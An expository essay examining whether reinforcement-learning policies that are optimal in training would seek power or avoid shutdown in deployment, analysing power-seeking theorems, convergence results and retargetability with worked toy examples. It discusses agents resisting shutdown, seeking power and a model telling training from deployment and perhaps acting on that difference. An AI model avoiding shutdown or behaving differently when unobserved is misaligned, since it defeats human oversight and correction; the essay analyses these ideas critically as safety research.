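# What Optimality on a Training Distribution Implies About Behavior in New Situations

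## Policies, rewards and the inference from training to deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its actions. The training procedure adjusts the program so that choices that led to high scores become more frequent. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and to shape the behavior of large language models that have already learned to predict text.

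Some arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe involve reinforcement learning. According to one, enough reinforcement learning produces a program that chooses optimally for its reward, and mathematical theorems show that such programs tend to gain power and avoid shutdown. An obvious objection is that the program has become optimal only for the situations it trained in, whereas the theorems concern optimal behavior in the situation where the program acts. How much this objection weakens the argument depends on what "optimal" means, which in turn depends on a few other definitions.

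### A robot, a can and a bin

A robot works in a corridor six squares long, with a wall at each end. It starts on square 1. An empty can is on square 3 and a bin is on square 5. On each turn the robot takes one *action*: it steps left, steps right, grabs or drops. The *state* is a full description of the current situation, which here is the positions of the robot and the can. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. A sensor in the bin gives a reward of 1 when the can lands in the bin, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other turn. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, whether a sensor, a program, another AI model or a person.

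The corridor also has dynamics, which are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. States, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor (explained below) make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

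A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For a corridor this small, the policy could be a table with one row per state. Modern systems instead use a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

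Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. The quickest policy for getting the can into the bin takes six actions (right, right, grab, right, right, drop), so its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A policy that wastes two steps on the way has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and one that never picks up the can has a return of 0. If γ were 1, the first two policies would have the same return.

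An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. The definition uses expected return because the environment's dynamics or the policy's choice of actions may be random. A policy is optimal only with respect to a specified reward function, environment and set of starting states.

The *training distribution* consists of the environments and states that the policy meets in training, and how often it meets each one. The example has one corridor and one starting position. Early in training, while the robot still makes many mistakes, it also passes through states that it hardly ever reaches later, such as standing on square 6 with the can untouched on square 3. *Deployment* is the use of the policy after training, say in an office building at night. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes a clean break between training and deployment,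 both for simplicity and to highlight what happens when a policy moves from one setting to another. The same simplification is useful here, though the distinction would be less clear for a system that keeps learning in use.

### The inference

With these terms the argument from optimality to power-seeking comes to three lines:

1. More training brings a policy to the optimum.
2. Optimal policies tend to seek power.
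3. So a well-trained policy will seek power when deployed.

Convergence theorems support the first line by guaranteeing that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm ends at an optimal policy. Power-seeking theorems support the second. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, a running robot can reach many different outcomes, and switching it off prevents it from bringing about anything further, whatever its reward function favors.

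Hardly anyone states the inference in this bare form. Turner and colleagues come fairly close when they write that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But they also say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and they leave the extension to learned, real-world policies for future work. They expect the main conclusions to carry over because the field aims to push learned policies toward optimality, which is a weaker form of the argument's first line. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli, two of the same group, grant that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and look for a property other than optimality that would support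 the same conclusions.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might treat human override as a cost, repeats the caution. It treats the theorems as proof of power-seeking in the settings they cover, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost, and that Turner has since warned against inferring anything about trained policies from optimal ones.

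The three lines are also only part of the case for catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which some misaligned systems seek power over humans and the problem grows until humanity has lost control entirely. In that argument, the theorems serve as formal support for instrumental convergence, the idea that a few means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad points out that this idea can refer to at least three claims of increasing strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Line 3 corresponds to the second claim, and an agent could seek power in the theorems' sense merely by staying switched on.

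Even for that more modest conclusion there is a gap between the premises, and a little notation makes it visible. Write J(π; R, E) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R in environment E, where E includes the starting states. Line 1 says that training produces a policy that maximizes J(π; R, E) when R is the training reward and E is the training distribution. Line 2 is about policies that maximize J(π; R, E) when E is the world in which the agent acts, and it says that for most choices of R those policies seek power. So "optimal" refers to the corridor in line 1 and to the office building in line 2. Nothing in either line says that a policy which is optimal in the corridor is optimal in the building. To make the argument valid one has to add something like this:

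2a. A policy that is optimal on its training distribution is also optimal, or nearly optimal, in deployment for a reward function typical of those counted in the theorems.

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including one that takes the agent straight to its own off switch. Knowing only that a deployed policy is optimal for some reward function therefore does not help predict its behavior.

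### How deployment can differ from training

Whether 2a is plausible depends a good deal on what has changed between the corridor and the building.

Sometimes the rules stay the same and only the state is new. Suppose a storeroom off the corridor stayed locked throughout training, and then a cleaner carries the robot in and sets it down beside a can. Steps, grabs and the bin all work as before, and the reward function covers the storeroom too, so we can ask whether the trained policy is optimal there. But the storeroom had zero weight in the training return, so nothing the policy would have done there could have changed its score.

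Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fail in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently, as when a robot in an unfamiliar storeroom bumps into shelves. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues an unintended goal, such as carrying every can to the doorway. The inference to power-seeking requires some kind of competence, because a robot that flounders in the storeroom isn't pursuing any goal.

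In other cases the dynamics change. For example, the policy may have learned the best action for every state of the corridor, so that no state is new to it, before someone waxes the floor. Each step now carries the robot two squares unless a wall stops it. The old policy is still optimal from square 1, where the robot slides to the can, grabs it, slides to the bin and drops it. From square 2, the robot slides past the can to square 4, turns back, slides past it again to square 2, and repeats this forever, for a return of zero. A better policy would step left first, so that the wall stops the robot on square 1, and then slide to the can and on to the bin, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The old policy is therefore optimal in only part of the waxed corridor.

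A robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building faces this sort of change, usually along with many new states. So does a robot that trained in an environment with no off switch and now works where any passer-by can press one. The off-switch case is directly relevant to the power-seeking theorems, because the robot never had the choice of avoiding shutdown during training.

If a customer uses the robot with an ordinary bin that has no sensor, the robot no longer receives rewards, and "optimal for the training reward" has no meaning until we specify what counts as the reward. We could use the rule the designers had in mind, a reward of 1 for each can in a bin, but someone would then have to decide whether an umbrella stand in the customer's building counts as a bin. We could instead use what the old sensor would have registered had it been present. These two definitions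 can disagree, because a stone would trip the sensor although it is not a can. Under a stricter definition, we could count only rewards that are actually assigned, but there are none, so all policies tie and are therefore optimal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and questions whether reward was ever the right thing to be optimal for. The essay also uses a robot that puts away trash, but here a person rewards it by pressing a button. Turner argues that the press only changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. It is not a measure of how good a state of affairs is for the robot to use, and the trained robot need not aim to have the button pressed. During training, "the trash is in the can" and "someone has pressed the button" are true together. Afterwards, a robot that can reach the button might do very well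 by one description and badly by the other, so whether its behavior counts as optimal depends on which description is stipulated as the reward.

Conversely, a deployment situation can differ from training but look the same to the policy. A policy acts on what it observes, and different states can produce the same observation. Suppose the robot's camera shows the familiar corridor, the bin and a can on square 3, but someone has left house keys in the can. The policy can't respond to the difference. If everything it has observed so far matches a training episode, it will do what it did in that episode (or choose with the same probabilities), and the keys will go in the bin. Its behavior is easy to predict here, but may no longer produce the result the designers wanted.

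How often this happens depends on the policy as well as the world, because one policy may detect a difference that another cannot. Ngo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 whether news articles could have been in the text it first trained on, and it classified them without error. When they removed explicit dates, the model still used other cues, such as a person in the story having held a different job when the model was trained. They take this as a sign that policies could become sensitive to differences between training and deployment, and suggest that a policy with long-term goals might act on even very small ones.

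Defenders of the inference reply that developers now train on so many varied tasks that the best policy across all of them would pursue goals in general, in unfamiliar environments as well as familiar ones. If so, 2a would be roughly true of such systems, because any narrower rule would fail somewhere in the training distribution. The dispute matters because developers can observe a heavily trained system only in the situations they give it, and must predict from those observations how it will behave in others.

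## What convergence to an optimal policy guarantees

The convergence theorems behind the first line of the argument guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm ends with a policy that acts optimally from every state, including states that an optimal policy would never enter. The conditions require training to reach all of those states too.

### Optimal from the start and optimal from everywhere

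An environment smaller than the corridor shows why the difference matters. The agent starts in a state with two actions. "Left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Right" gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, where action x gives a reward of 0.5, action y gives 0, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

Going left has a return of 1, while going right and then choosing x has a return of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the best choice at the start is left. A policy must also specify an action for the second state, but a policy that goes left at the start has a return of 1 whether it specifies x or y. Both policies are therefore optimal for a training distribution in which every episode begins at the start. If someone places the agent in the second state, the policy that chooses x gets a return of 0.5 and the one that chooses y gets 0.

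The number of such ties grows quickly with the number of unvisited states. If an optimal policy never visits k states, and each has m actions, then m^k deterministic policies share the training optimum, because the actions chosen in those states don't affect the return. In the corridor, the robot and the can have 36 possible arrangements before the episode ends (the can may be in the robot's grip or on any square except the bin's). The quickest route passes through six of them. The other 30 states have four actions each, so 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, policies do equally well from square 1.

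Game theory has a similar problem. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a shop owner threatens to sell at a loss if a rival opens across the street, and the rival stays away. This can be a Nash equilibrium even if a price war would ruin the owner, because the owner never has to start one. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every later point in the game too, including points that play never reaches. "Left, and y in the second state" is like the owner's threat because it includes a bad plan that does no harm as long as the agent never reaches the second state. The analogy is loose, since the owner's threat influences the rival and the agent's plan influences nobody. More importantly, a theorist can require subgame perfection as part of the definition of rational play, whereas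 a training process has to produce it.

In a Markov decision process, at least, an optimal policy always exists. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that some single policy is optimal from every state. In the small example, that policy is "left, and x in the second state".

### Three algorithms that find it

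Value iteration is the simplest of these algorithms. It keeps an estimate of the best achievable return from each state and repeatedly sweeps through all the states. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state (averaged, if the next state is random), and it stores the largest result as the state's new estimate. In the corridor, if all estimates start at 0, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to the state where the robot is at the bin holding the can. The second sweep gives 0.9 to the state one square back, and the sixth gives the starting state its correct value of 0.59. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge, and choosing the action with the highest estimate is then optimal in every state. Value iteration needs a complete model of the dynamics and rewards, and it updates every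 state in that model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which states an agent visits.

*Q-learning* does without the model. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it updates the entry for what the agent just did:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

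The step size α sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both step-size conditions. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as needed from a bad initial guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die down.

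The update changes only the entry for the action the agent took. If the agent in the small example never goes right, the other three entries stay at their initial values, say 0. The agent correctly prefers left, with an estimate approaching 1, but x and y remain tied at 0 in the second state, where the tie-breaking rule determines its choice. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many tries is a strong condition, but they write that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when rewards and transitions are random. They do relax it by not requiring the tries to form one continuous sequence, so an experimenter may place the agent in any state.

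Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. In the tabular version, each state and action has a number θ(s, a), and the policy chooses among the actions in s with probabilities proportional to exp(θ(s, a)), a rule called *softmax*. Each training step moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. The slope for a single entry is

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = n(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

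where n(s) is the expected number of visits to s in an episode (with later visits discounted), π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a there, and A(s, a), the *advantage*, is how much better a is than the policy's average choice in s.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to the best possible return from every state if the distribution of starting states gives every state a positive probability. The theorem assumes exact slopes and small steps, at most 0.000125 when γ is 0.9, and it puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The condition on starting states ensures that n(s) is never zero, which would make the slope zero for every action in that state. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence is guaranteed without this condition. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that it isn't, using an environment in which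 every state leads only back to itself. If the starting distribution omits one of these states, training never changes the policy there, so the final policy may not be optimal.

The two-state example is less clear-cut, because a softmax policy never gives "right" a probability of exactly zero. Even if every episode begins at the start, the policy still has a small chance of visiting the second state, so training with exact gradients slowly shifts it toward x. But that chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so the odds of x over y grow only like the logarithm of t. Doubling those odds means extending training from t steps to roughly t² steps. An agent that learns from sampled episodes would have stopped going right long before then.

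### When training reaches a state only rarely

If one training episode in a thousand begins in the second state, the two policies are no longer tied. The policy with x has an expected return of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.9995, and the policy with y has 0.999, so only the policy with x is optimal.

The learning signal is weak, though. Suppose the policy has converged to left but still chooses x with probability 0.5 and y otherwise. Then n is 0.001 for the second state, and the advantage of x is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The slope is the product of n, the probability of x and its advantage, which is 0.000125, a thousandth of what it would be if every episode began in that state. A developer who watched only the average return would have to notice a change in the fourth decimal place.

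Agarwal and colleagues measure this kind of thinness with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

D = max over states s of d*(s) / μ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in s, and d*(s) is the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends in s from the starting conditions used for evaluation. If we evaluate the agent from the second state and count only the time before the episode ends, d* is 1 there and D is 1/0.001, or 1,000. If we evaluate it from the start state, the optimal policy never enters the second state and D is about 1.001. If training never starts in the second state but we evaluate the agent from there, D is infinite. The coefficient measures how thinly the training starts cover the states an optimal policy would pass through in use. It compares two distributions over the same states of the same environment, so it doesn't measure the effect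 of a change in the dynamics, such as a waxed floor.

For a version of policy gradient that penalizes very small action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of steps needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. The bound grows with the square of D, so it is a million times larger when D is 1,000 than when D is 1. They also show that poor coverage can make training appear to have converged when the policy is still bad. In their example, a chain of states has a reward only at the far end, and one of four actions in each state leads toward it. If there are 600 intermediate states and the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ and training nearly stops, even though the return is at least 75 below the optimum.

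The *natural* policy gradient partly avoids the problem. It rescales each update so that the number of visits cancels out, and the policy then improves as fast in the second state as in the first. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for it that doesn't depend on D or on the number of states. With γ at 0.9, it gets within 0.01 of the best return in at most 20,000 updates. But the proof assumes exact advantages for every state that the agent could reach. Without a model, an agent can learn the reward for x only by going to the second state and trying x.

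Convergence can be slow even with full coverage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* describes a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training comes close to the best action within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities are swapped, training moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to escape it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a worse case, in which finding the optimal policy can take exponential time even though that policy takes the same action in every state until the episode ends.

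### What is known for neural networks

These results assume a separate table entry for each state and action. A neural network has no such entries, since every weight can affect the output in every state. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with anything other than a look-up table.

Some guarantees exist for idealized networks. In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) study two-layer networks with far more weights than the task requires, and assume independent training samples. Under those assumptions, the natural policy gradient converges to a globally optimal policy. The ordinary policy gradient converges to a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero, which is optimal under further regularity conditions. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) obtains a similar result in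 the mean-field regime, which treats the hidden layer as infinitely wide.

The algorithms in everyday use have weaker guarantees. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is among the most popular for robots, games and language models, but *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) still describes its convergence as "widely open". The paper's theorem bounds the smallest gradient that training encounters. One part of the bound shrinks as training continues, and the other shrinks only if the step size does. Even a tiny gradient doesn't prove that the policy is good, as the chain example shows.

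*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific result for language models. It treats a model's complete response to a prompt as one action and considers how likely the model is to produce a best response before reinforcement learning begins. In one constructed case, there is a single prompt and the model initially gives a best response at least one time in six. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of a best response falls until it is exponentially small. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for departing from the original model does not prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model does.

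With such resets, Huang and colleagues prove convergence to a nearly optimal policy for models that learn only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The number of samples and steps needed depends on how often the original model gives best responses, so training need not try every response, a considerable improvement on having to try every action infinitely often. However, they prove convergence only for the average reward over the training distribution, which excludes any prompt with zero weight there.

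### The argument from exploration

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the theorems don't apply to real-world agents "even in spirit". Suppose that taking drugs would be extremely rewarding, but the drugs are on the other side of the world. Value iteration would carry that high value back, state by state, to where you are now, and the resulting policy would be to make the journey. People avoid this because they don't have to try everything. An AI that tried every action even once "would quickly kill itself", so Turner thinks no sensible general agent will explore that way.

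In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes agrees that incomplete exploration is very important, since perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. The commenters also discuss agents that deliberately avoid exploring some things. If a trained agent can avoid experiences that would change it, its behavior helps determine which states the training distribution covers. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, is less impressed, mainly because he expects training to favor agents that pursue reward, which is a separate dispute.

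Turner is right about the conditions as stated. Death is less of an obstacle than the essay suggests, because many agents train in simulators or on text, where a fatal mistake only ends the episode, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem permits any number of restarts. But training still can't meet the condition, because there are too many possibilities to try. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies, and no feasible amount of training will try each of them even once.

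But "even in spirit" is too strong. The policy gradient still shifts probability toward actions with a positive advantage in states that training visits often, even if the agent hasn't explored the rest of the world. The result of Huang and colleagues also shows that a useful guarantee can depend on how often a model finds good responses. So a policy can become very good at its training tasks without exploring everything. But it then has no guarantee for the states that training missed, and the inference to power-seeking in deployment relies on those states.

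### What shared weights change

The strongest objection is that the count of 10¹⁸ corridor policies applies to a policy stored as a table, and office robots aren't trained that way. In a network, the weights that produce the right action on square 1 also produce the action on every other square. Training on some states therefore constrains what the policy does in the others, leaving far fewer than m^k possible policies.

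The two-state example can show this in an extreme form. Suppose the actions are colored buttons, one green and one red in each state, and the policy has a single weight, which sets the probability p of pressing green in both states. Left is green in the start state, and y is green in the second. The expected return from the start is then p + 0.45(1 − p)², which increases from p = 0 to p = 1. Training therefore drives p to 1, and the policy presses y in the second state. If x had been green there, the same procedure would have produced a policy that presses x. Training left this choice open for the table, but it determines the choice for the shared weight, and whether the choice is good depends on the button colors. When y is green, starting one episode in a thousand in the second state doesn't help, because the same weight controls both states and the start state has far more effect on the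 expected return.

Larger networks can tell the two states apart, so sharing constrains them less. For policies built on fixed features, *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) finds that global convergence depends much more on whether the features can preserve the ranking of the actions by reward than on how closely they can approximate the rewards. The paper studies single choices among a finite set of actions, without later states.

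*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examines starting states not seen in training. A state x is a list of D numbers, and the policy is a matrix K that turns it into a control signal, Kx. The next state is Ax + BKx, where the matrices A and B describe the system. The cost is the sum of the squared sizes of the states over a run of H steps, so an optimal policy brings the state to zero in one step. If the training starts don't span all D directions, infinitely many matrices are optimal in training, but the freedom is limited. With D = 5 and a single training start, 20 of the matrix's 25 degrees of freedom remain open, whereas a lookup table would leave a separate choice for each of infinitely many states.

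Which of these optimal matrices training finds depends on the states the system visited while the policy was still bad. Razin and colleagues start training from K = 0 and score the resulting policy on unseen directions. A score of 0 means perfect behavior, and 1 means no improvement on a baseline that is optimal in training but does nothing in those directions. In one system, the state never leaves the directions spanned by the training starts, and the score is exactly 1. In another, an uncontrolled state moves through all D directions in turn, and the score is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)². For D = 5, this bound is 0.64 with runs of 5 steps and about 0.03 with runs of 45. Each update improves the response to the states visited in that round, and the final policy keeps those improvements even though it no longer visits those states. An account of what training covered must therefore include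 the states visited in early episodes as well as those the final policy visits.

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to hover a simulated quadcopter. An untrained network lets both fall, so training includes low positions. The trained networks handled unseen starts below the training starts almost perfectly. By changing the training objective, the researchers also produced networks that did well from the training starts but badly from the unseen ones. Shared weights allowed this bad solution, but ordinary training didn't reach it. However, they note that current algorithms often do poorly from unseen starts in real-world control problems.

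This tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is its *inductive bias*. It makes behavior in new states predictable in principle. The network, its initial weights, the algorithm, the training environment and the random seeds together determine the final weights, which assign an action (or a set of probabilities) to every possible observation. For simple systems like the linear ones above, mathematicians can partly work out the result without running the training. No such theory exists for large networks, so in practice researchers predict a policy's behavior by testing it on new cases and looking for patterns.

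Predictable behavior can still be suboptimal. Suppose someone swaps the rewards for x and y, and the agent never enters the second state in training. Every training episode is unchanged, so the same algorithm with the same seeds produces the same weights and behavior, but the best action in the second state is now different. No learning method can get both versions right, because training provides no evidence about which version the agent is in. A network can still do well in new states that resemble the old ones in ways its inductive bias picks up, as the low starts of the pendulum did. In the two-state example, this requires the green button in the second state to be the rewarded one, which convergence at the start state can't ensure.

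## What power-seeking theorems assume about the agent

The power-seeking theorems do not model training. Turner and colleagues fix an environment, consider the possible reward functions for it, and work out what an optimal policy would do under each. To apply their results to a trained policy, one has to connect that policy to one of those reward functions in the environment where it now acts.

### Counting reward functions

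In this model, a reward function assigns one number to each state. The agent receives that number on every turn it spends in the state, and being switched off counts as a state.

Suppose an agent has two choices at the start. It can shut down, which leaves it in a state called Off forever, or it can enter a hub. From the hub it must move on to A, B or C, where it then stays forever. That makes six states, counting the start. Give them the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. After rescaling both returns by the same factor, the agent's comparison is:

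shut down: R(Off)

enter the hub: 0.1 × R(hub) + 0.9 × the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C)

The hub's own reward counts for too little to change the result, so the agent shuts down exactly when Off has the highest reward of the four states where it could stay. This happens in 180 of the 720 ways to assign the six numbers. In the other 540, or three quarters, entering the hub is optimal. A very shortsighted agent, with γ close to 0, would compare Off only with the hub and choose each in half of the assignments.

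Swapping rewards shows why the majority of reward functions favor the hub. A reward function with 5 on Off, 4 on A, 3 on B and 2 on C favors shutdown. Exchanging the reward on Off with the reward on A, B or C makes the hub optimal. Every reward function that favors shutdown therefore has three partners that favor the hub, and no two functions that favor shutdown share a partner.

An *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging the same reward values among the states. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor an option, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make only that option optimal as make only the alternative optimal. Here, the option is the hub and the alternative is shutdown.

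The theorem that covers the example applies in the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. It compares the patterns in which an agent could go on visiting states forever, such as staying in A. If one set of patterns includes a relabeled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns, then at least as many reward functions favor the larger set as the smaller one. A companion theorem holds for every γ, but it requires the copy to match turn by turn, and the turn spent in the hub breaks the match. Irregular randomness in the environment can break it too. The paper uses Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of lasting patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

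The theorem describes where an optimal agent ends up, which does not always show what it will do next. For example, a farsighted agent might start in the first of four rooms in a row, where the last room is Off and the agent can only stay put or move forward. Off is the best final room for a quarter of reward functions, but three quarters make it optimal to leave the first room, even though each step forward permanently removes an option.

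The optimal choice also doesn't always lead to the state with more formal power. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best return available from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions, rescaled and excluding the reward for the state itself. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws. In most simple cases, the optimal choice tends to lead to the state with more power. They also construct an exception, in which entering a state with power 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions and entering one with power 2/3 is optimal for the rest, because the state with more options is a detour on the way to most destinations.

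These fractions become probabilities when someone's beliefs about the reward treat all the states alike, for example because they take each state's reward to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find it hard to pick one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

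### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* starts from the observation that the swap argument requires only an agent that switches from shutdown to the hub when the rewards of Off and A are swapped. Many imperfect optimizers would do this.

Let X and Y be two sets of outcomes, such as {Off} and {A, B, C}. A setting of a decision procedure's parameters favors X if it makes the procedure more likely to choose from X than from Y, and favors Y if the reverse holds. The procedure is *retargetable* from X to Y if a single permutation turns every setting that favors X into one that favors Y. The parameters are often a reward function, but they can be anything that permutations act on. If n permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favor Y as favor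 X. In the hub example n is 3, which recovers the three-to-one majority. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings favor the hub as favor Off.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes is retargetable toward the larger set, given the right symmetries. This covers agents that pick at random among outcomes above some threshold, agents that favor better outcomes without always choosing the best, and even agents that seek the worst outcome, since Off has the lowest reward of the four lasting states in only a quarter of cases. An agent that ignores the reward and picks one of the four outcomes at random ends up in A, B or C three quarters of the time. An agent that picks *actions* at random would instead shut down half the time, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to turning a steering wheel at random instead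 of driving to a random destination. A simple learner that tries each option several times and then sticks with the best one is also retargetable. The standard example of a rule that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" one that always chooses shutdown, whatever its parameters.

Retargetability is a property of the procedure that produces a policy, whereas power-seeking is a property of the policy itself. To apply the idea to trained policies, Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure in a series of rooms. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. For an agent that goes to whichever final screen has the highest reward, they can answer this by counting the possible final screens. Far more of them require leaving the room than staying in it, because the player could be in other rooms,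 with other items and scores.

For reinforcement learning, they consider a reward at the end of the episode that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the amounts are, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. Another algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword there. If its policy still stays in the first room, where it can get only a key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two amounts would then make the policy leave to fetch the sword. The argument assumes that the amounts are positive and all different. If they were all equal, the authors write, inductive bias would produce agents that stay in the first room.

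Turner and Tadepalli call this analysis semi-formal, and it relies on reasoning about what the algorithms would learn. They speculate from it that better algorithms are usually more retargetable, because changing the reward can redirect an algorithm that can learn many tasks. They also suspect that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside the network, and that training with different rewards would instill different goals. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function.

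Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure approaches a limit that has the majority tendency, as value iteration approaches an optimal policy, it will show the same tendency after finitely many steps. If true, this would answer the objection that real training stops short of the optimum. The conjecture doesn't cover a change of environment, and neither does the analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the policy trains and acts in the same game. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, since training on a reward doesn't ensure that the policy will optimize it off the training distribution.

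### What a deployed policy would have to satisfy

Suppose a policy trained in a building with no off switch, and now faces the choice between Off and the hub for the first time. The 2021 theorem predicts its choice only with two further premises:

- In this new environment, the policy acts as if it were optimizing some reward function.
- That reward function comes from a source that gives the members of each orbit roughly equal chances.

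Every policy satisfies the first premise, because a constant reward makes all policies optimal. Excluding constant reward functions doesn't help much. If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, assigning 1 to whatever a given policy does in each state and 0 to everything else makes that policy the only optimal one. Rewards that depend on states alone are more restrictive. For example, an agent that keeps pacing between two rooms when it could settle in either can be optimal only if the rooms have equal rewards, because otherwise settling in the room with the higher reward would be better. In the shutdown example, however, both choices can be optimal without ties. Of the 720 reward functions, 180 make shutdown strictly better and 540 make the hub strictly better, so a policy known only to be optimal for one of them could choose either.

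The prediction therefore has to come from the second premise. If each of the four lasting states is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent should enter the hub with probability 3/4. If there is a 0.9 probability that training has given Off the highest reward, the probability of entering the hub is only 0.1. Both assumptions are consistent with the theorem, because the orbit contains 540 reward functions for which entering the hub is optimal and 180 for which it isn't, regardless of how likely each function is.

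Retargetability removes the need for optimality, but it still depends on which states training covers. If training never visits Off, the hub, A, B or C, then swapping the rewards of Off and A has no effect on the trained policy, just as swapping the rewards of x and y has none in the two-state example. The policy stays the same under these swaps, as it would under a rule that always shuts down or one that always enters the hub, so there is no three-to-one majority. Turner and Tadepalli make the equivalent point about their game, where rewards outside the first room can't influence a policy if the agent never leaves that room during training.

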